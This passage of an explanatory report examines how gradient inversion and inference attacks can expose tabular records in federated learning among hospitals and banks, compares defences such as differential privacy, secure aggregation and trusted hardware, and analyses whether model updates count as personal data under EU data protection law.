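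*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) treats attacks as nearly impossible once the gradients are small, and leaves that stage of training out of its safety condition. But its definition of that stage requires the gradient to be small for every record. A hospital's model may predict most patients well and still be badly wrong about a few, whose gradients remain large. These are likely to be patients with unusual records, who are also the easiest to identify.

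Attacks are also improving. *Cracking Federated Privacy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues) found that existing attacks work poorly when the model's initial weights vary, and introduced one that works better in that case. *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed for realistic settings. Even if today's attacks fail against a consortium, an operator can keep old updates and try again later with better methods.

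Any useful model reveals something about the records behind it, so it is more informative to measure what an attacker learns about a person beyond what anyone could have guessed than to ask whether anything leaks. At epoch 15, TabLeak recovers about one more field in 14 than guessing would. That extra field is trivial if it gives someone's working hours, but not if it gives a diagnosis. Vero and colleagues apply a very strict standard, arguing that federated learning fails in its purpose if it leaks any private information at all.

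### Has anyone attacked a working system?

None of the studies described so far documents such an attack on a working federation of hospitals, banks or insurers. The researchers attacked systems they had set up themselves, mostly with public data.

The absence of reported attacks in academic papers is weak evidence that none have happened, because institutions do not report breaches there. Regulators' breach records and court cases would be better places to look. An attack by an honest-but-curious operator would leave no trace in the clients' logs, and if a recovered row later surfaced, investigators might reasonably suspect an ordinary database theft.

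The closest real case is a regulator's review rather than an attack. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) reviewed the pilot and concluded that the local weights might contain sensitive information. It said gradient inversion attacks were not trivial but could let one participant reconstruct private information held by another. The pilot then ended without an extension.

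IMY assessed a risk, and the paper reports no attack on the pilot. Most of the paper's authors work at Scaleout Systems, a Swedish federated learning company, and they present the case as a warning that poorly understood risks can end useful projects. Their experiments cannot show whether IMY was too cautious, because the pilot used tabular data and they tested only images.

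## How well do noise, secure aggregation and secure hardware protect tables?

The attacks are less effective in practice, but a consortium cannot count on them failing. Its members can add random noise to what they send, use cryptography to hide individual updates, or run the server in secure hardware. These measures protect against different attackers. Hiding updates from the server, for example, does not protect against a rival bank that studies the joint model.

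### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change what a system releases. Suppose a hospital has two versions of its dataset, D and D′, that differ in one patient's record. A training method M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more protection. Many systems also include a small number δ (delta), often about one in 100,000, to allow for rare outputs that break the limit set by ε.

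The formula limits what an attacker can learn from the output. If the attacker starts with a 50% belief that a patient's record is in the data, the output can raise that belief to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). That is 52% for a budget (ε) of 0.1, 73% for a budget of 1 and 99% for a budget of 5.

Privacy budgets add up over training. A client that sends 100 updates with a budget of 0.1 each uses at most 10 in total. More careful accounting can prove a smaller total for the same noise.

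The guarantee does not cover general patterns, such as the link between smoking and medical charges.

### Clipping and adding noise

The noise has to be large enough to hide the most that one record could contribute, and a gradient has no natural maximum length. The usual method, DP-SGD, therefore sets one:

1. The client computes a separate gradient g for each record in the batch.
2. If a gradient is longer than a chosen limit C, the client scales it down to length C. This is clipping, and the formula is g × min(1, C / ‖g‖).
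3. The client adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every entry, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σC.
4. The client divides by the batch size and uses the result as its gradient.

A larger σ, the noise multiplier, gives a smaller ε.

Clipping alone does not stop the division attack. The diabetic patient in the earlier example had a weight gradient of (−0.126, −0.3, 0) and a bias gradient of −0.3, with a combined length of 0.44. Clipping to 0.2 scales them to (−0.057, −0.136, 0) and −0.136, and dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient still returns her record, (0.42, 1, 0).

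Suppose the client also adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 and draws 0.11, −0.05 and 0.19 for the weights and 0.08 for the bias. The division then gives (−0.95, 3.3, −3.4), which does not match any real person.

### One record, one customer or one institution

According to *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy* (2025), noise added during an institution's local training protects single records, while noise added when updates are combined protects everything the institution contributes. The paper also reports that both approaches produce noticeably worse models than training without noise.

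If each row in a bank's table is a payment, record-level protection hides only individual payments. A customer with 40 payments, each protected with a privacy budget of 0.5, has a combined budget of up to 20, which is almost no guarantee. To protect the customer as a whole, the bank would have to clip each customer's total contribution.

Institution-level protection hides whether a hospital took part. This is useful if membership of the consortium is secret, but hospitals usually take part under their own names. Their patients need protection more than the hospitals do, and record-level noise protects patients with less loss of accuracy.

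Protection also depends on who adds the noise. *Fed-IGTD* (Chushig-Muzo, Milara and colleagues, 2026) turns table rows into small images so that an image network can learn from them. In its institution-level scheme, each client clips its update and sends it without noise, and the server adds noise to the sum. This limits what other clients can learn from the joint model. But the server's operator sees each client's clipped update before the noise is added, so the scheme does not protect against the curious operator that most of the attacks assume.

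Clients that do not trust the server can add the noise themselves, but they need more of it in total. If five hospitals each add noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in their sum has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2. A trusted server would add noise only once, with a standard deviation of 1.

Adding noise to updates also doesn't protect anything else that clients exchange. In Fed-IGTD, each client reports the smallest and largest value of every column. The server combines these into overall limits, which each client uses to scale its own records. An insurer's largest claim is one customer's exact figure, so a consortium would do better to agree on plausible ranges in advance.

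### Noise against TabLeak

Vero and colleagues added noise to a client's gradient for batches of 32 records from the Adult census data. The table gives the percentage of fields each attack recovered and the accuracy of a model trained with the same noise.

| Noise (standard deviation) | TabLeak | Geiping and colleagues | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 66.6 | 84.6 |
| 0.001 | 75.4 | 64.1 | 84.5 |
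| 0.01 | 58.0 | 46.6 | 84.4 |
| 0.1 | 41.3 | 38.6 | 84.1 |

Guessing gets 58.0% on batches of this size, so noise of 0.01 removed TabLeak's entire advantage and lowered model accuracy by 0.2 points. With noise of 0.1, the attack did worse than guessing, probably because it was fitting the noise.

Noise of 0.1 lowered the model's accuracy by half a point, which is a small loss but larger than it looks. About three quarters of the people in Adult have low incomes, so a model that always predicts a low income is right about 75% of the time. Without noise, the trained model was only about ten points more accurate than that.

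The noise in this test does not provide differential privacy, because the clients did not clip their gradients. Noise of 0.01 on the average of 32 records amounts to 0.32 on their sum. If every record's gradient had a length of at most 0.32, the noise multiplier would be 1. Without clipping, an unusual patient's gradient could be many times longer and stand out despite the noise.

Vero and colleagues ran the same attack on noisy and clean gradients, so their test does not show what an attacker could recover by adapting to the noise. They note that specially designed attacks often break defences without a guarantee. They also found that smaller batches need more noise, which is a problem for small clinics. They call the experiment promising but expect the loss of model quality to limit the use of formal differential privacy.

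### Noise against TimberStrike

Di Gennaro and colleagues tested a version with clipping on boosted trees, using FedTree and the diabetes dataset of 728 people. The clients clipped g and h for every record and added noise to every histogram entry. They drew the noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than a bell curve. The table shows results averaged over trees of different depths.

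| Budget per histogram | Budget for all 100 trees | Model F1 score | Model AUC | Fields recovered (%) | Fields recovered from the first tree alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | None | 0.601 | 0.810 | 72.8 | 65.5 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.536 | 0.781 | 70.5 | 60.7 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 0.481 | 0.650 | 61.6 | 60.0 |
| 0.125 | 25 | 0.448 | 0.605 | 54.4 | 60.3 |

The noise hurt the model more than the attack. With the weakest noise, the attack recovered only about two percentage points fewer fields, while the model's F1 score fell by a tenth. With the strongest noise, the model's AUC was 0.605, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. At that setting, the attacker did better by stopping after the first tree, recovering 60.3% of fields rather than 54.4%, so the higher figure is the better measure of the attack's strength. Di Gennaro and colleagues don't report how many fields an attacker could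 recover by guessing, so it is unclear how much of the 60.3% came from the patients' data.

They say the budget per histogram is what matters, because each histogram is a separate release. But an attacker in the consortium collects all 100 trees, so the overall budget better describes a patient's exposure. Even the smallest overall budget, 25, allows one patient's record to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^25, or about 72 billion. The noise badly damaged the model without providing a meaningful privacy guarantee.

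A better method might give better results. FedTree fully supported differential privacy only for vertical learning, so Di Gennaro and colleagues extended that support to horizontal learning themselves. The dataset was also very small.

### Noise against attribute inference

Diana and colleagues tested attribute inference against DP-SGD with a privacy budget of 1, much stricter than the budget in the TimberStrike test. The table gives the percentage of people whose missing field the new attack inferred correctly. The malicious operator had 50 extra rounds.

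| Data and missing field | Curious operator, no noise | Curious operator, with noise | Malicious operator, no noise | Malicious operator, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance charges, smoking | 95.9 | 94.2 | 96.8 | 94.3 |
| Incomes in Louisiana, gender | 75.3 | 48.7 | 94.3 | 71.4 |
| Incomes across the US, gender | 55.8 | 58.1 | 78.1 | 57.3 |

The figures without noise cover all clients, while those with noise cover one client chosen at random, so small differences between them mean little. Noise had the clearest effect on the national data, where a malicious operator's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 57.3%. That test had no built-in link between gender and income, so most of the accuracy the operator had gained by interfering probably came from individual records, and noise removed it. Smoking remained easy to infer because it can be predicted from the charges.

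The Louisiana result is less reassuring than it looks, because an older gradient attack correctly inferred 77.7% of genders despite the noise. That figure depended on someone who knew the true answers choosing the best rounds to attack. Without that, the attack inferred 59.3% correctly.

Diana and colleagues chose the clipping limit that gave the lowest error but do not report that error, so their test does not show whether the noisy models were still accurate enough for an insurer to use.

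Noise also worked against membership inference in the NIST test on soybean genes, where the best attack did no better than random guessing under heavy noise.

### Why small hospitals pay more

The noise depends on the clipping limit, not on the number of patients, so a hospital with few patients must add as much noise as a large one but has less data to average it over.

A rough calculation shows the scale of the problem. After clipping, the average gradient of N records has a length of at most C. Each of the model's d weights receives noise with a standard deviation of σC / N, so the noise as a whole has a length of about √d × σC / N. Dividing the second length by the first gives

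noise / largest possible signal ≈ σ√d / N

The same formula applies to institution-level protection if N is the number of clients. The table uses a noise multiplier of 1.

| Model | N = 5 | N = 32 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with 21,000 weights | 29 | 4.5 | 0.14 |
| Logistic regression with 106 weights | 2.1 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Noise points in a random direction at each step and partly cancels out over many steps, so training can still work when the ratio is above 1. But a ratio of 29 explains why institution-level noise makes a small consortium's models so much worse. Chushig-Muzo and colleagues tested this noise with five clients on five datasets, including health and financial data, and the models became substantially worse at moderate privacy budgets. They separated the effects of noise and clipping and found that noise caused most of the loss.

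A small hospital also uses up its privacy budget faster, because each patient's record takes part in a larger share of the training steps. With batches of 32, each record takes part in about a third of the steps at a clinic with 100 patients, and in about one step in 300 at a hospital with 10,000. The larger hospital can therefore train for longer with the same noise.

Differential privacy makes rare outcomes especially hard to learn. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (Tertulino, 2025) divided MIMIC-IV records among five simulated clients. One client, a labour and delivery unit, had a single death in more than 20,000 admissions. Differential privacy requires the model to come out almost the same with or without that patient's record, so the model can learn very little from it.

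Tertulino's best federated model, trained without noise, had an AUC of 0.897, compared with 0.929 for a model trained on pooled records. It performed worst for the smallest and most distinctive units. Noise would worsen both problems, although Tertulino's figures do not show by how much.

Accuracy can hide the damage that noise does to predictions of rare outcomes. About 2% of the patients in Tertulino's study died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would be about 98% accurate. Chushig-Muzo and colleagues found that macro-F1, which gives rare and common outcomes equal weight, was more sensitive than accuracy when outcomes were unbalanced. A consortium should therefore check how noise affects predictions for patients with the rare outcome.

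*Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) rates the loss of accuracy from differential privacy as medium to high and warns that even a small drop may matter in clinical decisions. It adds that hospitals must decide how much privacy loss they accept, measure it during training and set a rule for stopping when they reach that limit.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server add up the clients' updates without seeing any individual update. *The Capacity of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2026) credits the idea to Bonawitz and colleagues and describes two phases, in which the clients first set up related random keys and then send updates masked with those keys.

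Suppose Hospital A's update is 5, Hospital B's is 3, and the two have secretly agreed on the random number 7. A adds 7 to its update and sends 12, while B subtracts 7 from its update and sends −4. The server adds 12 and −4 to get 8, the sum of the two updates, without receiving either update itself.

Real systems use whole numbers in a fixed range that wraps around like a clock, and draw the masks from the entire range, so a masked update looks completely random. Clients must first round their updates to whole numbers. *DisAgg* (2026) found that rounding made almost no difference to the model if the range had at least 2³² values. Unlike noise, the masks cancel out, so they don't reduce accuracy.

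If B's connection fails before it sends its update, A's mask does not cancel and the server is left with 12. Some protocols can recover from this, but the one in *Perfectly-Private Analog Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2025) requires every participant to be present. This would be impractical for phones but may suit a consortium whose members are nearly always available.

#### Too few clients, or too many colluding

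Secure aggregation needs more than two clients. If two hospitals both receive the sum of their updates, each can subtract its own to get the other's, and no protocol can prevent this.

With more clients, protection depends on how many of them collude. Suppose Hospital C joins with an update of 4, and each pair of hospitals agrees on a mask: 7 for A and B, 2 for A and C, and 9 for B and C. The first hospital in each pair adds the mask and the second subtracts it.

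| Hospital | Update | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 7 + 2 | 14 |
| B | 3 | − 7 + 9 | 5 |
| C | 4 | − 2 − 9 | −7 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

If B shares its masks and its update with the server's operator, the operator can subtract the mask of 7 from A's message to get 14 − 7 = 7, but the mask of 2 still hides A's update. The operator also learns that A's and C's updates add up to 12 − 3 = 9. If C colludes too, the operator can remove the last mask and recover A's update.

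An operator who can enrol clients could also create fake ones and combine a real hospital's update only with theirs. This is easier among millions of anonymous phones than in a consortium whose members know one another.

#### What the sum still reveals

With secure aggregation, the operator sees only the sum of the participants' gradients, which is equivalent to one gradient computed on a larger batch. If four hospitals each compute a gradient on 32 records, the sum is equivalent to a gradient on a batch of 128. On the Adult dataset, TabLeak beat guessing by about 21 points for batches of 32 and ten for batches of 128, so secure aggregation would roughly halve its lead in this case. Secure aggregation also hides which hospital a record came from.

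Secure aggregation protects less well against a malicious operator. The certified attack by Diana and colleagues recovered every record from gradients that combined data from 2,048 people, and the sum of several hospitals' gradients has the same form. The attack should therefore work on that sum if the hospitals use FedSGD and include all their records in every round, although the operator would not know which hospital each patient attended. Di Gennaro and colleagues also describe Loki, an attack that alters the model and works despite secure aggregation.

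Secure aggregation hides updates only from the server, so it doesn't limit what other clients can learn. The TimberStrike attack uses trees and totals that every client receives, and adding clients barely reduced its accuracy.

The finished model can also leak private information. In one test on incomes, the attribute inference attack by Diana and colleagues, using only the joint model, was at least as accurate as an older attack that used a client's updates. With the model that best fitted the client's own records, it was up to 30 points more accurate. Secure aggregation can prevent the operator from obtaining that model if the clients check that they all received the same joint model.

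#### Costs and combination with noise

Diana and colleagues note that secure aggregation adds a lot of computation and handles sparse updates inefficiently. The second problem matters for tables with hundreds of drug or diagnosis columns, where most of a gradient's entries can be zero. Secure aggregation adds masks that turn those zeros into random numbers, so the client has to send them all. But the masks also stop the operator from seeing which drugs appear in a batch.

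Hiding the updates also stops the server from spotting a client that sends harmful updates to corrupt the model. Diana and colleagues cite research showing that some of these attacks succeed because the training is secret.

Secure aggregation can also reduce the noise each hospital needs to add. If five hospitals each add noise with a standard deviation of 0.45, the noise in their sum has a standard deviation of about 1, the same as a trusted server would add. Masks hide the individual updates, so the operator never sees one protected by only 0.45 of noise. *DisAgg* describes the combination as giving a strong, provable guarantee. The guarantee weakens if hospitals collude, because four of them can subtract their own updates and noise from the sum, leaving the fifth's update with only 0.45 of noise.

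### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets the server add up updates without decrypting them. As a simplified example, if client A encodes its update of 5 as 2⁵ and client B encodes its update of 3 as 2³, the server can multiply them to get 2⁸, whose exponent is the sum of the updates. Anyone could work out these exponents, so real schemes hide them by using much larger numbers and adding randomness.

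The clients hold the key, so neither the server's operator nor an intruder sees the updates or their sum. This is stronger than secure aggregation, which lets the operator see the sum. A malicious operator that cannot read the results gains little by altering the model.

With homomorphic encryption, clients must trust whoever holds the decryption key. If all the hospitals share one key, any one of them can expose everyone by passing it to the operator. The hospitals can instead split the key so that several must cooperate to decrypt anything. Every hospital still sees the decrypted total, so homomorphic encryption does not stop TimberStrike.

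Di Gennaro and colleagues say that the practical use of homomorphic encryption is limited because servers can perform only some operations on encrypted data. They can add encrypted histograms, which is why encrypted boosting systems like Nvidia's work. Choosing the best test for a tree from encrypted totals is much harder, so the clients usually have to decrypt the totals first.

### Trusted execution environments

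A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor. Its memory is encrypted so that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read it. The hardware can issue a signed statement of which program is running, which clients can check before they send anything. If the program only averages updates and returns the result, an operator cannot inspect an update or send out an altered model.

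The program has access to the unencrypted updates, so it can also check them for sabotage, which is difficult under secure aggregation. But Diana and colleagues describe building a reliable system of this kind for federated learning as an open challenge, because of limited resources and the communication needed to connect the verified programs.

The clients still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, the program and the people who checked it. The hardware can also fail. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract secrets from Intel's protected environments. The hardware also gives no protection against the other clients, because they still receive the joint model.

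Swift's fraud trial was designed to run the server, managed by Swift, in a trusted execution environment and to use secure aggregation, according to *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* by Dave and Santhanagopalan (2024) of Google Cloud. This would make it hard for either Swift or the owner of the machines to read a bank's update. The article does not mention noise, so the plan as described has no specific protection against a bank that studies the joint model. The article is also a company announcement about a trial with artificial transactions, not a security test.

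### Cheaper measures

A consortium can reduce leakage without new cryptography. The simplest way is to use larger batches, but a client's batch cannot be larger than its dataset, and a malicious operator can still separate the records in a large batch.

Using a smaller model can reduce leakage with almost no loss of accuracy. Vero and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on their four datasets and separately attacked batches of 32. The table compares a logistic regression, a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons and a network with three hidden layers of 400 neurons. All figures are percentages.

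| Dataset | Model accuracy, logistic regression | Model accuracy, 50 neurons | Model accuracy, 3 × 400 neurons | Fields recovered, logistic regression | Fields recovered, 3 × 400 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.7 | 84.9 | 84.7 | 44.5 | 89.6 |
| German Credit | 73.0 | 80.0 | 79.4 | 54.8 | 99.8 |
| Lawschool Admissions | 87.4 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 61.5 | 97.3 |
| Health Heritage | 80.9 | 81.2 | 81.1 | 27.4 | 85.7 |

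The largest network was no more than 0.2 points more accurate than the smallest on any dataset, but it exposed nearly all the fields. Vero and colleagues recommend small neural networks because logistic regression was clearly less accurate on some data, though it was within 0.3 points of the best model on Adult and Health Heritage. They trained these models on pooled data and recorded the best accuracy on the test set, so the accuracy of federated models may differ. A long series of updates from a linear model can also reveal more than a single update.

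Dropping unnecessary columns helps against every attacker, because nobody can reconstruct a field that is not in the table, although they may be able to infer it from the others. Even a column that shows only whether a test result is missing can reveal something about a patient's health. Tertulino's table had such a column for each of 11 laboratory tests. Only 12% of admissions had a lactate result, since doctors order the test mainly for very ill patients. Having any lactate result therefore suggests that a patient was very ill.

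Recording data less precisely also limits what an attack can reveal. If a hospital records ages in ten-year bands, even an exact attack returns "60 to 69" instead of 62, and more people match the recovered row. Grouping rare diagnoses makes it less likely that a patient is the only one in a batch with a particular code. None of the studies described so far measured how much this helps. Age bands may also be easier to recover than exact ages, because TabLeak recovers categories more accurately than numbers. Rounding ages to the nearest ten but keeping them as numbers might avoid this.

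### Which protection works against whom

The table assumes that each protection works as designed and that the clients use it alone.

| Protection | Curious server operator | Malicious server operator | Another client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping and noise by each client, per record | Limits what the operator learns about one record | The same limit, if clients stop when they have spent the budget | The same limit |
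| Noise added by the server | None | None | Limits what the joint model reveals |
| Secure aggregation | Hides single updates but not the sum | Weak, because an altered model can expose records in the sum | None |
| Homomorphic encryption, with the key held by clients | Hides the updates and the sum | Strong, unless a client shares the key | None |
| Trusted execution environment | Hides the updates | Prevents altered models, if clients verify the program | None |
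| Larger batches | Fewer fields recovered | Little | Little against attacks on trees |
| Smaller neural networks | Fewer fields recovered | Untested here | Untested here |
| Fewer or coarser fields | Less to recover | Less to recover | Less to recover |

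## Does data protection law treat model updates as personal data?

Data protection law covers information about people whom someone could realistically identify. If an attacker could recover a patient's record from a hospital's model update, the update is probably personal data. The hospital then needs a legal basis for sending it, has to tell patients who receives it, needs a contract with whoever runs the server, and may have to report a leak. If nobody could realistically identify a patient from the update, the hospital has these duties only for the records it trains on.

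European regulators treat model updates as personal data in some cases but not others, and they expect each consortium to work out which applies to its own system.

### The European test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the methods that the data holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time required and the available technology.

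The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains how to apply the test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft is open for comments until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), so details may change.

Under the EDPB's standard, an attacker can identify a person without learning their name, by distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. A row describing a 62-year-old woman with heart failure who spent nine days in a particular hospital could meet this standard if only one patient fits the description.

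Totals can be personal data too. In one EDPB example, a company publishes the combined pay of its six engineers, €550,000. An internal report gives €480,000 for a team of five of them, so anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. An attacker who subtracts one patient's contribution from a gradient to expose another's is using the same method.

The chance of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant for everyone in the data. A technique that exposes even one person is enough to fail this test, if the attacker has good reason to trust the result. If an attacker estimates a whole workforce's salaries, gets one right and cannot tell which, the EDPB does not count that as a successful inference. An attack that certifies each recovered row therefore creates a clearer legal problem than TabLeak, which gives only a degree of confidence. But TabLeak is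 accurate enough on small batches that the difference may not matter.

The test does not cover general patterns. If a server operator could infer just as well without a customer's record that she smokes, the EDPB would not treat the inference as coming from her data. It suggests comparing what an attacker can infer from data produced with and without the person's record. The smoking experiment by Diana, Marfoq and colleagues would probably show a difference, but their national income experiment might not, because noise removed most of the malicious operator's gain.

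### Health data and financial data

Health and genetic data are among the GDPR's special categories, which organisations may process only under an exemption, such as explicit consent or research under a law that provides safeguards. Incomes, debts and insurance premiums are not in these categories, although a payment to a cancer clinic can reveal something about a customer's health.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which deals with AI models, cites a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority. The court held that if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set. A gradient mixes the data columns it is computed from even more thoroughly. By the same reasoning, if an update computed partly from diagnoses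 counts as personal data, the whole update would need an exemption.

### Whose ability to identify people counts?

An update can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Court of Justice ruled on this question in September 2025, in a case involving the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. The SRB had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the failed bank Banco Popular Español and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them it would share the comments.

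The court's press release describes two parts of the ruling that matter for federated learning (Court of Justice of the EU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025)). First, coded data is not personal data for everyone in every case, because the coding may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. Second, the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected their comments, so it had to tell them about the transfer even if Deloitte could not identify them.

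The case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that these rules share the GDPR's definitions. A hospital that can identify patients from its own updates would therefore probably have to tell them who runs the server, even if the operator could not identify anyone.

The EDPB's draft applies the ruling in a way that makes it hard for a server operator to argue that updates are not personal data because it lacks the skill to identify anyone. If a vendor runs the server on a hospital's behalf, any update that is personal data for the hospital is also personal data for the vendor, even if nobody at the vendor knows how to invert a gradient. For an operator acting for its own purposes, the test is what the operator itself could do, including by hiring a specialist. If it is reasonably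 likely to give updates to an insurer that could recognise its policyholders in them, the updates are personal data for both the operator and the insurer.

A consortium agreement that forbids inversion does not settle whether model updates are personal data. The EDPB accepts a contractual ban only as a complement to technical measures, not as the equivalent of a legal ban. It also cautions against relying on an operator's lack of motivation, though the risks an operator would run do count. The argument that a regulated host has little reason to attack its own clients therefore carries less weight in law than it might in practice.

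### What regulators say about models and updates

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of someone extracting personal training data from it, either directly or through queries, is insignificant. The opinion concerns trained models, but the same test closely fits a FedAvg update, which is also a set of model weights.

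The opinion also lists evidence that regulators can ask for, including differential privacy and tests against attribute inference, membership inference and reconstruction. Another item is the ratio of training data to parameters. In a clinic with 50 patients, the 21,000-weight network that Vero and colleagues attacked would have 420 weights per patient, while a logistic regression on the same columns would have about two.

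The EDPB warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the test covers. A consortium that had tested its tables only against attacks designed for photographs would have a weak case for anonymity. An organisation that cannot document its claim of anonymity may be in breach of the GDPR for that reason alone.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, wrote the technology briefing *Federated Learning* (2025) with Spain's data protection agency. The briefing advises organisations not to assume that model updates or the resulting models are anonymous. It recommends assessing the risk at the outset, and assessing the local models that clients exchange as well as the final one. It does not represent the EDPS's official policy.

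The briefing calls reconstruction from updates "complicated" and says it "will only work for a fraction of the training data". This fairly summarizes the research on photographs but understates the risk for small tables and malicious servers, where some attacks have recovered every record. The briefing's advice to test each system does not depend on that estimate.

National regulators have begun to apply these ideas. Sweden's regulator concluded that the local weights in the heart failure pilot might contain sensitive information. Norway's regulator has examined the question with Finterai, a start-up that wanted banks to jointly train models that detect money laundering.

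### A clinic with 50 patients

Suppose a clinic trains a small neural network on 50 patients and sends its updates to the server without noise or masking. Its batches can include at most 50 patients, and at that size both TabLeak and the exact attacks recover a great deal of the training data. Extra local training would make little difference, as the FedAvg tests on similarly small clients showed.

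The operator also knows which clinic sent the update, so a recovered row has only 50 possible owners. In the earlier example, an estimated 0.0075% of patients share the 62-year-old's sex, approximate age, diagnosis and length of stay, so the chance that any of the other 49 patients matches her is about 0.4%.

The EDPB does not treat an isolated row as conclusive. The clinic would still need to ask whether the operator could use the row to identify a real person, perhaps with outside information. That is plausible if a health insurer hosts the server, and less so if a software company does. But if the software company acts on the clinic's instructions, identifiability would be judged from the clinic's position, and the clinic has the patients' files.

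The clinic should therefore treat its plain updates as health data. Sending them requires both a legal basis and an exemption from the ban on processing special categories of personal data. It would be risky to argue that the attacks might fail against this network, because the clinic has to prove its claim.

The clinic could also switch to a simpler model. For a site this small, that is the more realistic way to make updates anonymous, provided that the privacy budget for all of training stays small. By the rough formula in the previous section, noise with a multiplier of 1 would be 2.9 times as long as the largest possible signal from 50 patients for a network with 21,000 weights, but only 0.21 times as long for a logistic regression with 106 weights.

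### Thirteen banks with masked, noisy updates

Suppose 13 banks train a fraud model with secure aggregation. Each bank limits any one customer's contribution to its update, adds noise, and masks the update so that the operator sees only the sum of all the banks' updates.

The operator could unmask a single bank's update only with the help of all 12 other banks or through a flaw in the cryptography. The EDPB accepts that encryption can support anonymisation, but asks whether anyone could reverse it by means reasonably likely to be used. An independent operator could probably argue that a masked update is anonymous in its hands. A vendor acting for the banks probably could not, because each bank can remove its own mask. The vendor would therefore still need a data processing contract, even though it cannot read the updates.

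The legal status of the sum, and of the model the banks receive, depends mainly on the noise. The EDPB names differential privacy as a technique that regulators should look for, but sets no limit on the privacy budget, ε. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain person is in a dataset of fraud suspects. With a total budget of 1, the model can raise that estimate to at most 2.7%. With a total budget of 8, it could raise it to 97%. Banks could describe both models as differentially private, but the guarantee strongly supports a claim of anonymity only for the first.

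The guarantee also has to cover all of a customer's data, not just a single payment, because the EDPB's draft treats everything known to relate to one person as one record, even if it fills many rows of a table.

Data that is anonymous today can become personal data as attacks improve, so the EDPB advises organisations to reassess from time to time whether their data is still anonymous. This gives differential privacy a legal advantage over attack tests, because a correctly calculated privacy budget also limits what future attacks can reveal.

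Even a strong guarantee would not take the banks outside the GDPR, because training on customer records and adding the noise are both processing of personal data. The EDPB presumes that a bank's existing legal basis also covers anonymisation if the anonymisation is part of the same activity and serves the same purpose.

### Controllers, joint controllers and processors

The GDPR assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data. Joint controllers make those decisions together, and a processor handles data on a controller's behalf. The EDPB expects organisations to settle these roles before they start processing data for a model. Each party's role depends on what it actually does, even if a consortium's contract describes it differently.

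| Party | Likely role |
|---|---|
| A clinic or bank that trains on its own records | Controller for that training |
| Members that together choose the purpose, the columns and the model | Joint controllers for the shared training |
| A vendor or neutral body that runs the server on the members' instructions | Processor |
| A member that also hosts the server | Joint controller |
| A vendor that keeps updates to improve its own products | Controller for that use |
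| An operator that alters the model to extract records | Controller for the extraction, and in breach of its instructions |

Joint controllers must agree on who informs patients, who answers their requests and who reports breaches. Patients may exercise their rights against any of them. Hiding the updates does not remove this responsibility, because the Court of Justice has held that an organisation can be a joint controller of data it cannot access.

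Members also depend on one another's compliance. If one hospital had no legal basis for using its records, and the joint model retains some of them, the other members may be using unlawfully processed data. The EDPB says that an organisation deploying a model developed by someone else should check for this, in more detail where the use is riskier. If the model is demonstrably anonymous, the hospital's breach should not affect the other members' later use of it.

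### When is an impact assessment due?

A controller must assess the impact on people's rights before it starts any processing likely to put those rights at high risk. The GDPR's examples include large-scale processing of special categories of data, and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects, such as refusing a loan.

A clinic with 50 patients does not process data on a large scale by itself, but a consortium of hospitals may. EU regulators have also published nine warning signs and advise that a project with two of them usually needs an assessment. The clinic's project has at least three: sensitive data, vulnerable people and new technology. The banks' project scores customers on a large scale and could lead a bank to block someone's payments. Both the clinic and the banks should carry out an assessment.

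The members can share one assessment if their operations and risks are similar. If a high risk remains after they add safeguards, they must consult the regulator before training begins. An assessment has to show that the processing is proportionate, and the EDPS suggests that federated learning can make this easier because the records stay where they are.

### Has the EU changed the definition?

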